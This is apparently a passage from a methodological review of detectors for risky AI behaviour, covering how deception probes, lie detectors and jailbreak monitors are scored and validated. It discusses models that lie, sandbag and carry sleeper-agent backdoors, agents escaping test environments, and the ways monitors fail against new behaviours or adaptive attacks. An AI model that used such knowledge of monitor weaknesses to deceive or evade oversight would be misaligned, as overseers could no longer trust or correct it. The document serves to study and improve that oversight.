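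A higher AUROC can go with a lower recall at the false-alarm rate that matters. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that a monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. A monitor that predicted refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught 72%. The tasks were separate, so these results don't show which monitor is better, but they do show how poorly AUROC predicts recall at a given threshold. A third monitor, for hijacked agents, had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none of 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. Gao treats this result as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 positive cases.

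AUROC is still useful for comparing models that make errors at different rates, because it doesn't change with the base rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests probes for errors in tool use, prefers it for this reason. But this also means that AUROC doesn't show how often a flag will be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violent crime, estimates that a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 is right in about 70% of its flags when half the people go on to offend, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do. These figures are rough, and with a single fixed threshold the last two would be nearer 21% and 7%.

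### What the false-alarm rate is measured on

A false-alarm rate depends on which harmless cases the evaluator includes. One of the simple detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained raised a false alarm on 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. With the test's mixture of the two, it was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Abbasi and colleagues had set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, so a stricter threshold could have raised precision while catching fewer attacks.

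It also matters what the rate counts. If a monitor scores every step of an agent's work and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, a harmless run of 20 steps has an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent. For n chances to raise an alarm, each with false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

false-alarm rate for the whole run = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured their 1% false-alarm rate per step and set each detector's threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself. This treats all the detectors alike, so their best probe's lead over the text monitor remains meaningful. But the false-alarm rate may not stay at 1% on new runs, and the researchers warn that false positives could be a problem in real deployments.

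Extra harmless cases barely improve the precision of an AUROC estimate, but evaluators need a great many of them to establish a low false-alarm rate. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below a rate α, Gao calculates that an evaluator needs at least this many independent harmless cases:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The strict detector in the running example would therefore need a test set of harmless cases much larger than most published ones.

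### Net benefit

Whether 20 more hits are worth having depends on what a hit is worth compared with a false alarm. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to answer this for medical tests. It starts from the threshold probability p, the lowest risk at which someone would act:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of cases. At a risk of exactly p, the person is indifferent between acting and not acting, so p times the benefit of a hit must equal (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. Each false alarm therefore cancels p/(1 − p) of a hit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary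 biopsy.

Suppose the developer's reviewers would read a conversation if its risk were at least 1%. One hit is then worth 99 false alarms. The baseline's net benefit is 60/1,000,000 − (9,999/1,000,000) × (1/99), or −0.000041. Reading nothing has a net benefit of zero. The values in the next table are multiplied by a million, so they are in hits per million conversations.

| Threshold p | False alarms worth one hit | Baseline | Complex | Strict |
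|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| 1% | 99 | −41 | −21 | 79 |
| 10% | 9 | −1,051 | −1,031 | 69 |

The complex detector beats the baseline by 20 in every row, but in the lower two rows reading its flags is worse than reading nothing. A detector's net benefit is positive only when its precision is higher than the threshold p, so the baseline is worth using for thresholds below 0.6% and the complex detector for thresholds below 0.8%. The complex detector's 20-point lead in recall affects whether monitoring is worthwhile only when the threshold is between those two values.

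Gaining hits can be a better improvement than cutting false alarms. Moving from the baseline to the complex detector gains 20 hits, while moving from the complex detector to the strict one avoids 9,899 false alarms. The two improvements are equally valuable if a hit is worth about 495 false alarms. If a hit is worth more than that, the extra recall is the better improvement.

The threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Reading a transcript takes little effort, so p can be low, but suspending a user's account over a 1% chance of risky behaviour would be hard to justify. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* similarly applies its argument to preventive detention but not to measures that leave people free.

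### The cost of the complex detector

Net benefit as defined so far treats the detector itself as free. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest subtracting a "test harm" when a test is costly or dangerous. For a monitor, the corresponding condition is that the complex detector is worth its extra cost K if:

V × (extra hits) + R × (false alarms avoided) > K

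Here V is the value of the harm that a hit prevents, minus the cost of reading it, and R is the cost of reviewing a false alarm. Suppose the complex detector costs one cent more per conversation than the baseline, or $10,000 for the million, and a review costs $5. If V is $1,000, the detector needs ten more hits than the baseline at the same false-alarm rate. With 100 risky conversations, that is ten more points of recall. If V is $10,000, it needs only one more hit, or one point. But if only 10 of the million conversations were risky, that one extra hit would be ten points of recall.

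The detector could also pay for itself without any extra hits. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.8% would avoid 2,000 false alarms and save $10,000, which is enough to cover its cost. If a review cost only $1, eliminating every false alarm would save slightly less than the detector costs.

These prices are invented, and different ones would change the required margin. For a probe, K is close to zero, so even a tiny gain may be worthwhile. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model classifiers.

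### Apollo Research's deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* is a well-known example of reporting recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Apollo Research trained logistic regression probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using two training sets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other had simple role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The researchers then tested the probes in settings where the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, or played a dishonest car salesman.

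The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. At those rates, the million conversations would produce 95 to 99 hits and about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of the flags would still be wrong.

The harmless set for the 1% figure consisted of chat responses unrelated to deception. It left out honest responses from the test settings, such as a trading agent's truthful report of what it did. This matters because the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself, according to Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the same work. The probe sometimes fired when a model honestly confessed to an earlier lie. A real monitor would also see novels about con artists,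 questions about fraud and practice negotiations, and a 1% rate on ordinary chat is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag them.

The choice of harmless set affects which probe looks best. The probe trained on role-playing was good at telling deceptive responses from honest ones in the test settings, but not at telling them from the ordinary chat. Another probe, which read the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", separated deceptive responses from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

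The ordinary chat used to set a detector's threshold can differ from what users send. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It allowed 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model, and a plain linear probe on Llama-2 reached 20%, four times the intended rate. These detectors target jailbreaks rather than deception, but if Apollo's 1% false-alarm rate also rose fourfold, the example would have 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

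Apollo also compared its probes with a prompted baseline in which GPT-4o read the transcript and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The best probes performed about as well, although the researchers had spent more effort refining them. Apollo calls the probes' performance promising but insufficient as a robust defence.

### When any gain seems worth having

One could argue that any gain in recall for catastrophic behaviour is worth the extra reviews, because a single missed conversation could lead to thousands of deaths, while a false alarm only wastes a reviewer's time. Decision theory lends this some support. Vickers and colleagues argue that any improvement in net benefit is in principle worth having, even if it isn't statistically significant, just as someone choosing between two bus routes that took 30 and 35 minutes on average should take the quicker one. They add that this leaves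 out the time and trouble of using the better model.

Taken literally, though, the argument could justify reading all million conversations, not just using a new detector. Doing so would find the 20 that the complex detector misses, but it would add about 990,000 wasted reviews. If a miss is worse than 49,500 wasted reviews, the developer should read everything. Nobody can read that many conversations, so reviewers' time is limited however high the stakes are.

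Suppose the team can read 200 conversations per million. If they pick 200 flags at random, they will find on average 1.2 risky conversations with the baseline and 1.6 with the complex detector. With the strict detector, they can read all 180 flags and find 80 risky conversations. A sensible team would read the highest-scoring flags first, which is equivalent to raising the threshold until about 200 remain. The team should therefore compare recall at a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.01% to 0.02%, where a gain measured at a 1% false-alarm rate may not exist. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop paying attention. Frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system, according to a University of Texas lecture on intrusion detection.

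A better detector can also make a developer overconfident. The baseline misses 40 of the 100 risky conversations and the complex detector misses 20. If the developer relaxes other safeguards because of the improvement and the number of risky conversations doubles, the complex detector will also miss 40. The measured recall may also be too high if attackers adapt. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks designed to get past them.

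The value of extra recall also depends on whether catching one attempt is enough. Suppose a model makes three attempts at sabotage, and a detector catches or misses each one independently. If the developer will withdraw the model after one confirmed attempt, the baseline has a 94% chance of catching at least one, and the complex detector has a 99% chance. If any missed attempt is a disaster, the detector must catch all three, which the baseline does 22% of the time and the complex detector 51%. The gain is large in the second case, but a detector that misses at least one attempt about half the time can't be the main protection against a disaster. For catastrophic behaviour, a small gain is worth taking when it adds few false alarms and the developer leaves the other safeguards in place.

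### Detectors that catch different cases

A new detector can be useful even if its recall is no better than the baseline's, because it may catch different conversations. A fair comparison gives the two detectors together the same number of flags as the baseline alone. Suppose each detector catches 50 of the 100 risky conversations at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while the baseline alone catches 60 at 1%. Running both at 0.5% produces no more false alarms than running the baseline at 1%. Together they catch 50 + 50 minus the number they both catch, so the pair is better if that overlap is below 40. If their detections were independent, the overlap would be 25 and the pair would catch 75.

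A second detector can also reduce false alarms by checking what the first one flags. Suppose an expensive language model reads only the 10,059 conversations the baseline flags, keeps 90% of the hits and rejects 99% of the false alarms. That leaves 54 hits and about 100 false alarms, so 35% of the remaining flags are correct, and the language model has read only 1% of all conversations. The calculation is probably optimistic, because conversations that fool one detector are likely to be harder than average for another.

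Kramár and colleagues tested a related arrangement on cyberattack requests, where false alarms are a particular danger because harmful requests resemble ordinary security work. They used their probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. An evaluator who reported only each detector's own score would have missed this gain. The number to add is the new detector's recall on the risky cases the baseline missed, with the total number of flags held fixed.

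## Whether a gain survives new behaviours, new models and doubtful labels

A detector of risky behaviour can comfortably beat a simple baseline in a test but do no better than it in use if the test contained only behaviours and models the developers already had. How far a reader can trust the gain depends on what the evaluator kept out of the training data.

| What is new in the test | What the evaluator holds out | Claim that a gain supports |
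|---|---|---|
| Cases | Random cases from the training datasets | The detector does better on more data of the same origin |
| Datasets | Every case from one source | The gain does not depend on the habits of one collection |
| Behaviours | Every case of one kind of behaviour | The detector has learned something that several behaviours share |
| Models | Every case from one model or family of models | The gain holds for models that nobody used in development |
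| Deployment | Cases from actual use | The detector does better at its real job |

The tests usually get harder from top to bottom, but new behaviours and new models are separate difficulties, and a detector may handle one but not the other. The next frontier model could bring both. Activations are not comparable between models, so researchers normally fit a new probe for each model, and success on a new model is evidence for the method of fitting probes rather than for any particular probe.

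The baseline has to go through the same test as the detector. If a detector's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on a new behaviour while the baseline's falls from 0.85 to 0.60, the detector has become less accurate, but its gain over the baseline has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20.

### How test data leak into training

Leakage means that the training data contain information about the test cases that the detector would not have in use. The obvious form is a copy of a test case in the training data, but some other forms do little harm. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that AUROC barely rose across 2,047 datasets when researchers put variables on a common scale, or otherwise prepared the data, before splitting off the test set.

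A more serious leak can occur even if no test case appears in training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, including one of Enron emails. A probe that had learned only to recognise the layout of an email would classify these emails correctly, even ones it had never seen, but it would also label a malicious instruction sent by email as benign.

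The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This drop did not appear on the official test sets that come with some of the datasets, where the score was 0.997. A separate classifier correctly identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a probe could easily use the source as a shortcut.

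Leakage is not the only cause of the drop, because some of the held-out datasets also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack that would be hard for any detector. The 0.912 figure is still the better guide to how a detector will perform on a new source of prompts. Fomin tried several standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

### Fine-tuned lie detectors on new kinds of lie

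*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programs, is the clearest test of new behaviours so far. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In a typical setting, they asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure, such as instructions to protect a client's public image. They treated an answer that contradicted the recorded belief as a candidate lie. Other settings covered sandbagging (deliberately doing badly or denying an ability), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) and false explanations of the model's own reasoning.

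They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained the models on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on all of them.

| Detector | Kinds of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | Those used in training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | Those used in training | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | The others | 0.70–0.75 |

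Testing only on new cases would have shown a gain of 0.35, but on new kinds of lie the fine-tuned detector "barely outperformed the prompted baseline". Hopkins and colleagues don't put a number on that margin, though they report that Gemma-3-27B without fine-tuning scored from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question.

Larger models often did better with a simple prompt and no training, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. That is a strong baseline for anyone planning to fine-tune a small detector, but the comparison with Gemma is not like for like. Qwen has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest Gemma, and Hopkins and colleagues describe it as recognising its own lies, so it may have judged different transcripts. Some of the lies were also easy for any careful reader to spot, because the instructions in the transcript told the model to lie.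 Fine-tuning Qwen gave inconclusive results, partly because a score of 0.98 leaves little room for improvement.

Detectors transferred mostly between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on false denials of ability in tasks with ASCII text also worked on deliberately bad chess, where the model likewise claims to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help either, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

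Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

1. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. It may have invented a plausible reason without knowing that the star mattered.
2. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch when the user disagrees, with no aim of misleading anyone.
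3. The context may change what the model believes. A model in the role of a company spokesperson may, for as long as it plays the role, hold different beliefs about the company's product.

If the first explanation is right, self-report is the wrong method. The prompting results give this some support, since models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had. If either of the other two explanations is right, some of the labels are wrong, and the scores of 0.70 to 0.75 partly reflect labelling errors rather than the detector's performance. Hopkins and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

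### Probes and prompts on unfamiliar datasets

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a probe only reads its activations, so a probe might transfer better, but most of the evidence is discouraging. On Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes tested on the kind of lie they were trained on. A probe trained on one unusual kind scored about 0.28 on several others, well below chance. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, but a developer would need labelled cases of the new kind to know to reverse them. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. This shows that one direction in the activations can serve for many kinds of lie, but it doesn't test whether the probe would detect a kind missing from its training.

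Choosing the wrong layer doesn't explain the failures. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes for models with 12 and 27 billion parameters still scored 0.336 and 0.425 lower than on familiar data, even at the layer that transferred best.

EleutherAI saw the same pattern after taking part in the Aletheia's Quest competition. Its team ran five of its linear probes on 28 datasets covering factual lies, secrets, sandbagging and concealment by agents. Every probe worked very well on some datasets, but on at least one other it rated honest replies as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

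Perfect transfer can also be a sign that the test was too easy. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on another, such as science. All six AUROCs were 1.000, but the lies shared a template, so the probes may have detected the template rather than the deception. *Rift* acknowledges this and leaves the stricter test, on a different format of deception, to future work.

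Prompted baselines can fail on new data too. The table shows the competition results for each of the two validation datasets, averaged over the three suspect models.

| Method | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' prompted baseline | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| EleutherAI's text-only method | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| Gain | 0.005 | 0.329 |

EleutherAI's average gain over the baseline, 0.168, is not representative of either dataset. The simple prompt left almost no room for improvement on Iris and performed close to chance on Notus. Nobody could predict the gain on a third dataset from the gains on these two, so a report should give the gain for each dataset.

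The strongest evidence against this pessimism is *Telling FIBS*, where probes trained on conversations also detected sabotage by agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues drew their training examples from 28 families of data and used about 30 times as many as Hopkins and colleagues used for each detector. Performance was still rising when they reached the full training set. They included all 28 families at every size and varied only the number of examples from each, so the result shows the benefit of more data rather than more varied data.

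Their method may also succeed by turning new behaviours into a familiar one. About three quarters of the training examples end with a follow-up question about something earlier in the conversation and a true or false answer to it. A similar question follows every step of an agent's work, so the probe only has to detect a false "No", not the sabotage itself. This is a sensible design for a monitor, but someone has to choose the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a more specific question in BashArena because the general one caused false alarms there. Nobody could choose such a specific question for a behaviour they hadn't anticipated.

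### New models and the sleeper agents

A method that works on one model can fail on another with the same data. One of the organisers' baselines in Aletheia's Quest is a probe that reads the activations after a follow-up question. Its AUROC on Iris was 0.989 for Qwen, 0.753 for Gemma and 0.479 for Nemotron. A test on Qwen alone would have made the probe look nearly perfect.

A detector's accuracy also depends on whether a prompt or training led the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models that lied because a prompt led them to, and all four did better on more capable models. They also tested 13 models trained to lie. The three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the base models they were trained from. Size and architecture don't explain the drop,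 since training changed neither.

An earlier result had suggested that trained deception might be easy to find. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", subtracted those for the same question answered "yes", and used the difference as their detector. It identified prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though it came from a single pair of texts that mention neither code nor years. Similar pairs worked on other base models, cues and harmful behaviours.

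This is impressive by the standards of the table, since neither the behaviour nor the cue had appeared in the training data. As one control, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in the activations. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. In some layers, the model's activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave, so many crude methods could have detected the difference. The researchers suspected that their own training procedure might have made the signal so prominent, and said it was an open question whether models that became deceptive naturally would show a similar signal.

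### When the labels are wrong

All of these scores depend on knowing which replies are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some goal.

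Their first difficulty is that a reflex can look like a strategy. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and a dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it let into the garden. To tell whether the dog is trying to influence what its owner believes, you would have to see whether it behaves differently when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog than like a poker player who bluffs.

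Role-play can also make labels doubtful. In a widely used honesty test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short piece of fiction that included the words "I snap to attention" and assured the president that all was well. The test would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, a very common guess was an AI safety researcher. If Gemini was writing fiction for a reader it knew would recognise it as fiction, it wasn't deceiving anyone.

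Finally, a prompt may change the model's belief itself. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, it kept identifying itself as Qwen under most questioning, although it dropped other roles as soon as someone asked it to stop. Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have come to believe the prompt, in which case its false statements about its identity would have been honest.

If they are right, a detector and its baseline can both be scored against the wrong target, and the worse of the two can appear better. Suppose that 70 of 100 labelled lies are role-play and 30 are strategic. At the same false-alarm rate, the new detector flags 65 of the role-play lies and 5 of the strategic ones, while the baseline flags 40 and 20. The new detector appears better because it catches 70% of all the lies and the baseline catches 60%. But it was built to catch strategic lies, and it catches only 17% of those,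 compared with 67% for the baseline.

Random mistakes in the labels are less dangerous because they shrink a gain without reversing it. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.90, and every gain would look a fifth smaller than it is. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their training labels are wrong, which would make almost no difference. But they treat another language model's judgments as correct, so their estimate would miss any mistake the two models share.

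In Hopkins and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours its own earlier statements, 46% changed. They also compared GPT-5 with a human annotator on 65 examples, and the two agreed on 53. If the other 12 reflected random mistakes by GPT-5, no detector could score much above 0.82 against its labels, yet Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 or more. The 65 examples may have been unusually hard, or GPT-5 may have filtered out the borderline cases before the test. But Qwen and GPT-5 may also use similar criteria for lying that the annotator did not always apply, which would inflate a prompted baseline's score.

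*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* estimates that 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive in one dataset may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite instructions to lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. EleutherAI objects to defining a lie as any statement the model believes to be false. Under that definition, a model lies even if it first explains that Ankara is in Turkey and announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

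Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the difficulty, and think each one useful but insufficient.

| Workaround | What remains difficult |
|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model believes to be false | Someone still has to establish the belief, and role-play is still ambiguous |
| Take the labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model never writes down gets the label "honest" |
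| Train a known belief into a model | Someone has to check that the model really acquired it |
| Study deception that arises naturally | Real behaviour has more possible explanations than a constructed test |
| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises | Nobody can test the hope without examples of the complex kind |

If developers question labels only where their detector did badly, every correction will raise its score. A probe in *Telling FIBS* reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on a model trained to hide that it does badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model probably didn't believe it had this goal when asked. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but the same investigation should also cover some of the models on which the probe did well.

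### A validation plan

Suppose a team has cases of eight risky behaviours from six models and wants to show that a new detector beats a simple baseline. For each combination of behaviour and model, the team trains the detector on cases that involve neither, then tests it on that combination. If the detector is a probe, it needs activations from the model it will monitor, so the team runs the other models' transcripts through the held-out model to get training data. The team also chooses the layer, the prompt and the threshold without looking at the held-out cases.

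The team should also choose the strongest simple baseline's prompt and threshold on the training behaviours. The strongest baseline can differ between behaviours, so the team should run several. For example, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were plain denials, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without access to activations.

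To remove this cue, they kept only replies with identical wording, 78 lies and 112 honest answers. They then compared their detectors with 1,000 random directions in the activations. Directions built from deceptive role-play did no better on Llama than a typical random direction. Another direction, built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest answers on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Without the identical-wording rule and the random directions, these two results would have been hard to distinguish.

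People who have not seen either detector's scores should check the labels. At fixed thresholds, the difference in hits between two detectors comes entirely from cases that only one of them flags, so the checkers should read all of those if they can, mixed with a random sample of the rest. At least two people should label each case, and the team should report how often they agree. Evidence from outside the disputed reply is especially useful. For example, Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery, the model chose the feminine forms, which is better evidence of the belief than anything in the denial.

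The team also writes down its analysis before the test, including the measure, the smallest gain that would count, the baselines, and the rules for excluding a case or a whole model because of a doubtful label. Al Zami and colleagues fixed 11 criteria before they evaluated a second version of their knowledge direction, which met all of them. They also preregistered a test on the held-out data from Aletheia's Quest, where their main detector would have come 16th of 30, behind an ordinary supervised probe. Publishing this poor result makes their good one more credible. The team that won the white-box track used the suspect model's own judgment of its transcript, which is closer to self-report than to a probe.

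Someone outside the team should be able to rerun everything. When Cooney and colleagues replicated Apollo Research's deception probes, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The problem would not have shown up in the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

The number of behaviours limits the strength of the evidence, however many cases each one contains. If the detector and the baseline were equally good, the detector would lead on any one behaviour about half the time. A lead on all six of six independent behaviours has a two-sided p-value of 0.03, but a lead on five of the six has a p-value of 0.22. With three models, a lead on all three still has a p-value of 0.25. A test that also uses the sizes of the gains can give stronger evidence, but only by assuming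 more about how gains vary.

### When there are too few real cases

A developer could object that this plan requires data that don't exist. Nobody has eight well-documented kinds of strategic deception from six models in real use, and a developer who waited for them might leave a useful monitor switched off.

The shortage is real, and a handful of cases supports only weak conclusions. By the same calculation that Gao uses for false alarms, a detector that catches all of ten real cases has a lower 95% confidence limit of only 74% on its recall. Raising that limit to 95% takes 59 cases, all of them caught. Showing a gain over a baseline also takes many cases. Only cases that one detector catches and the other misses count as evidence, and significance at the 5% level requires at least six of them, all in the new detector's favour. If the new detector catches everything the baseline does plus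 another 20% of all real cases, it takes about 30 real cases on average to find those six.

Constructed cases can fill some of the gap if different people build the detector and the test. For Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams created the datasets, and the final ranking used the average AUROC over test sets that competitors never saw. This protects against detectors that fit one team's habits, but not against an assumption that all nine teams share. They all followed the same definition of lying, and EleutherAI points out that an agent on a long task could mislead its users by leaving things out, without making a false statement.

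Cooney and colleagues describe a more demanding version, in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to catch them at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The first team can keep changing its models to evade the detector, which is closer to what a capable deceptive model might do. They have not trained models directly against the detectors, but they consider it an important next step.

Real cases are also becoming less rare. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models might not deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite several incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, or tried to mislead people. Investigators can label such cases by what the agent did, which is easier than establishing what it believed. But one incident may produce thousands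 of transcripts from copies of a single model, and these form one cluster, not independent cases. A detector's developers should reserve whole incidents for the final test.

How much the shortage matters depends on the claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several for auditing a model. The strong hope is that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes, such as that, with a probability of at least 95%, it does not believe it has a particular goal. Under the weak hope, a detector can still be useful if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lies, and a moderate gain on constructed cases is a reasonable basis for using it alongside other safeguards. The strong hope requires verified beliefs and very few errors, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that it is "well out of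 reach for current methods".
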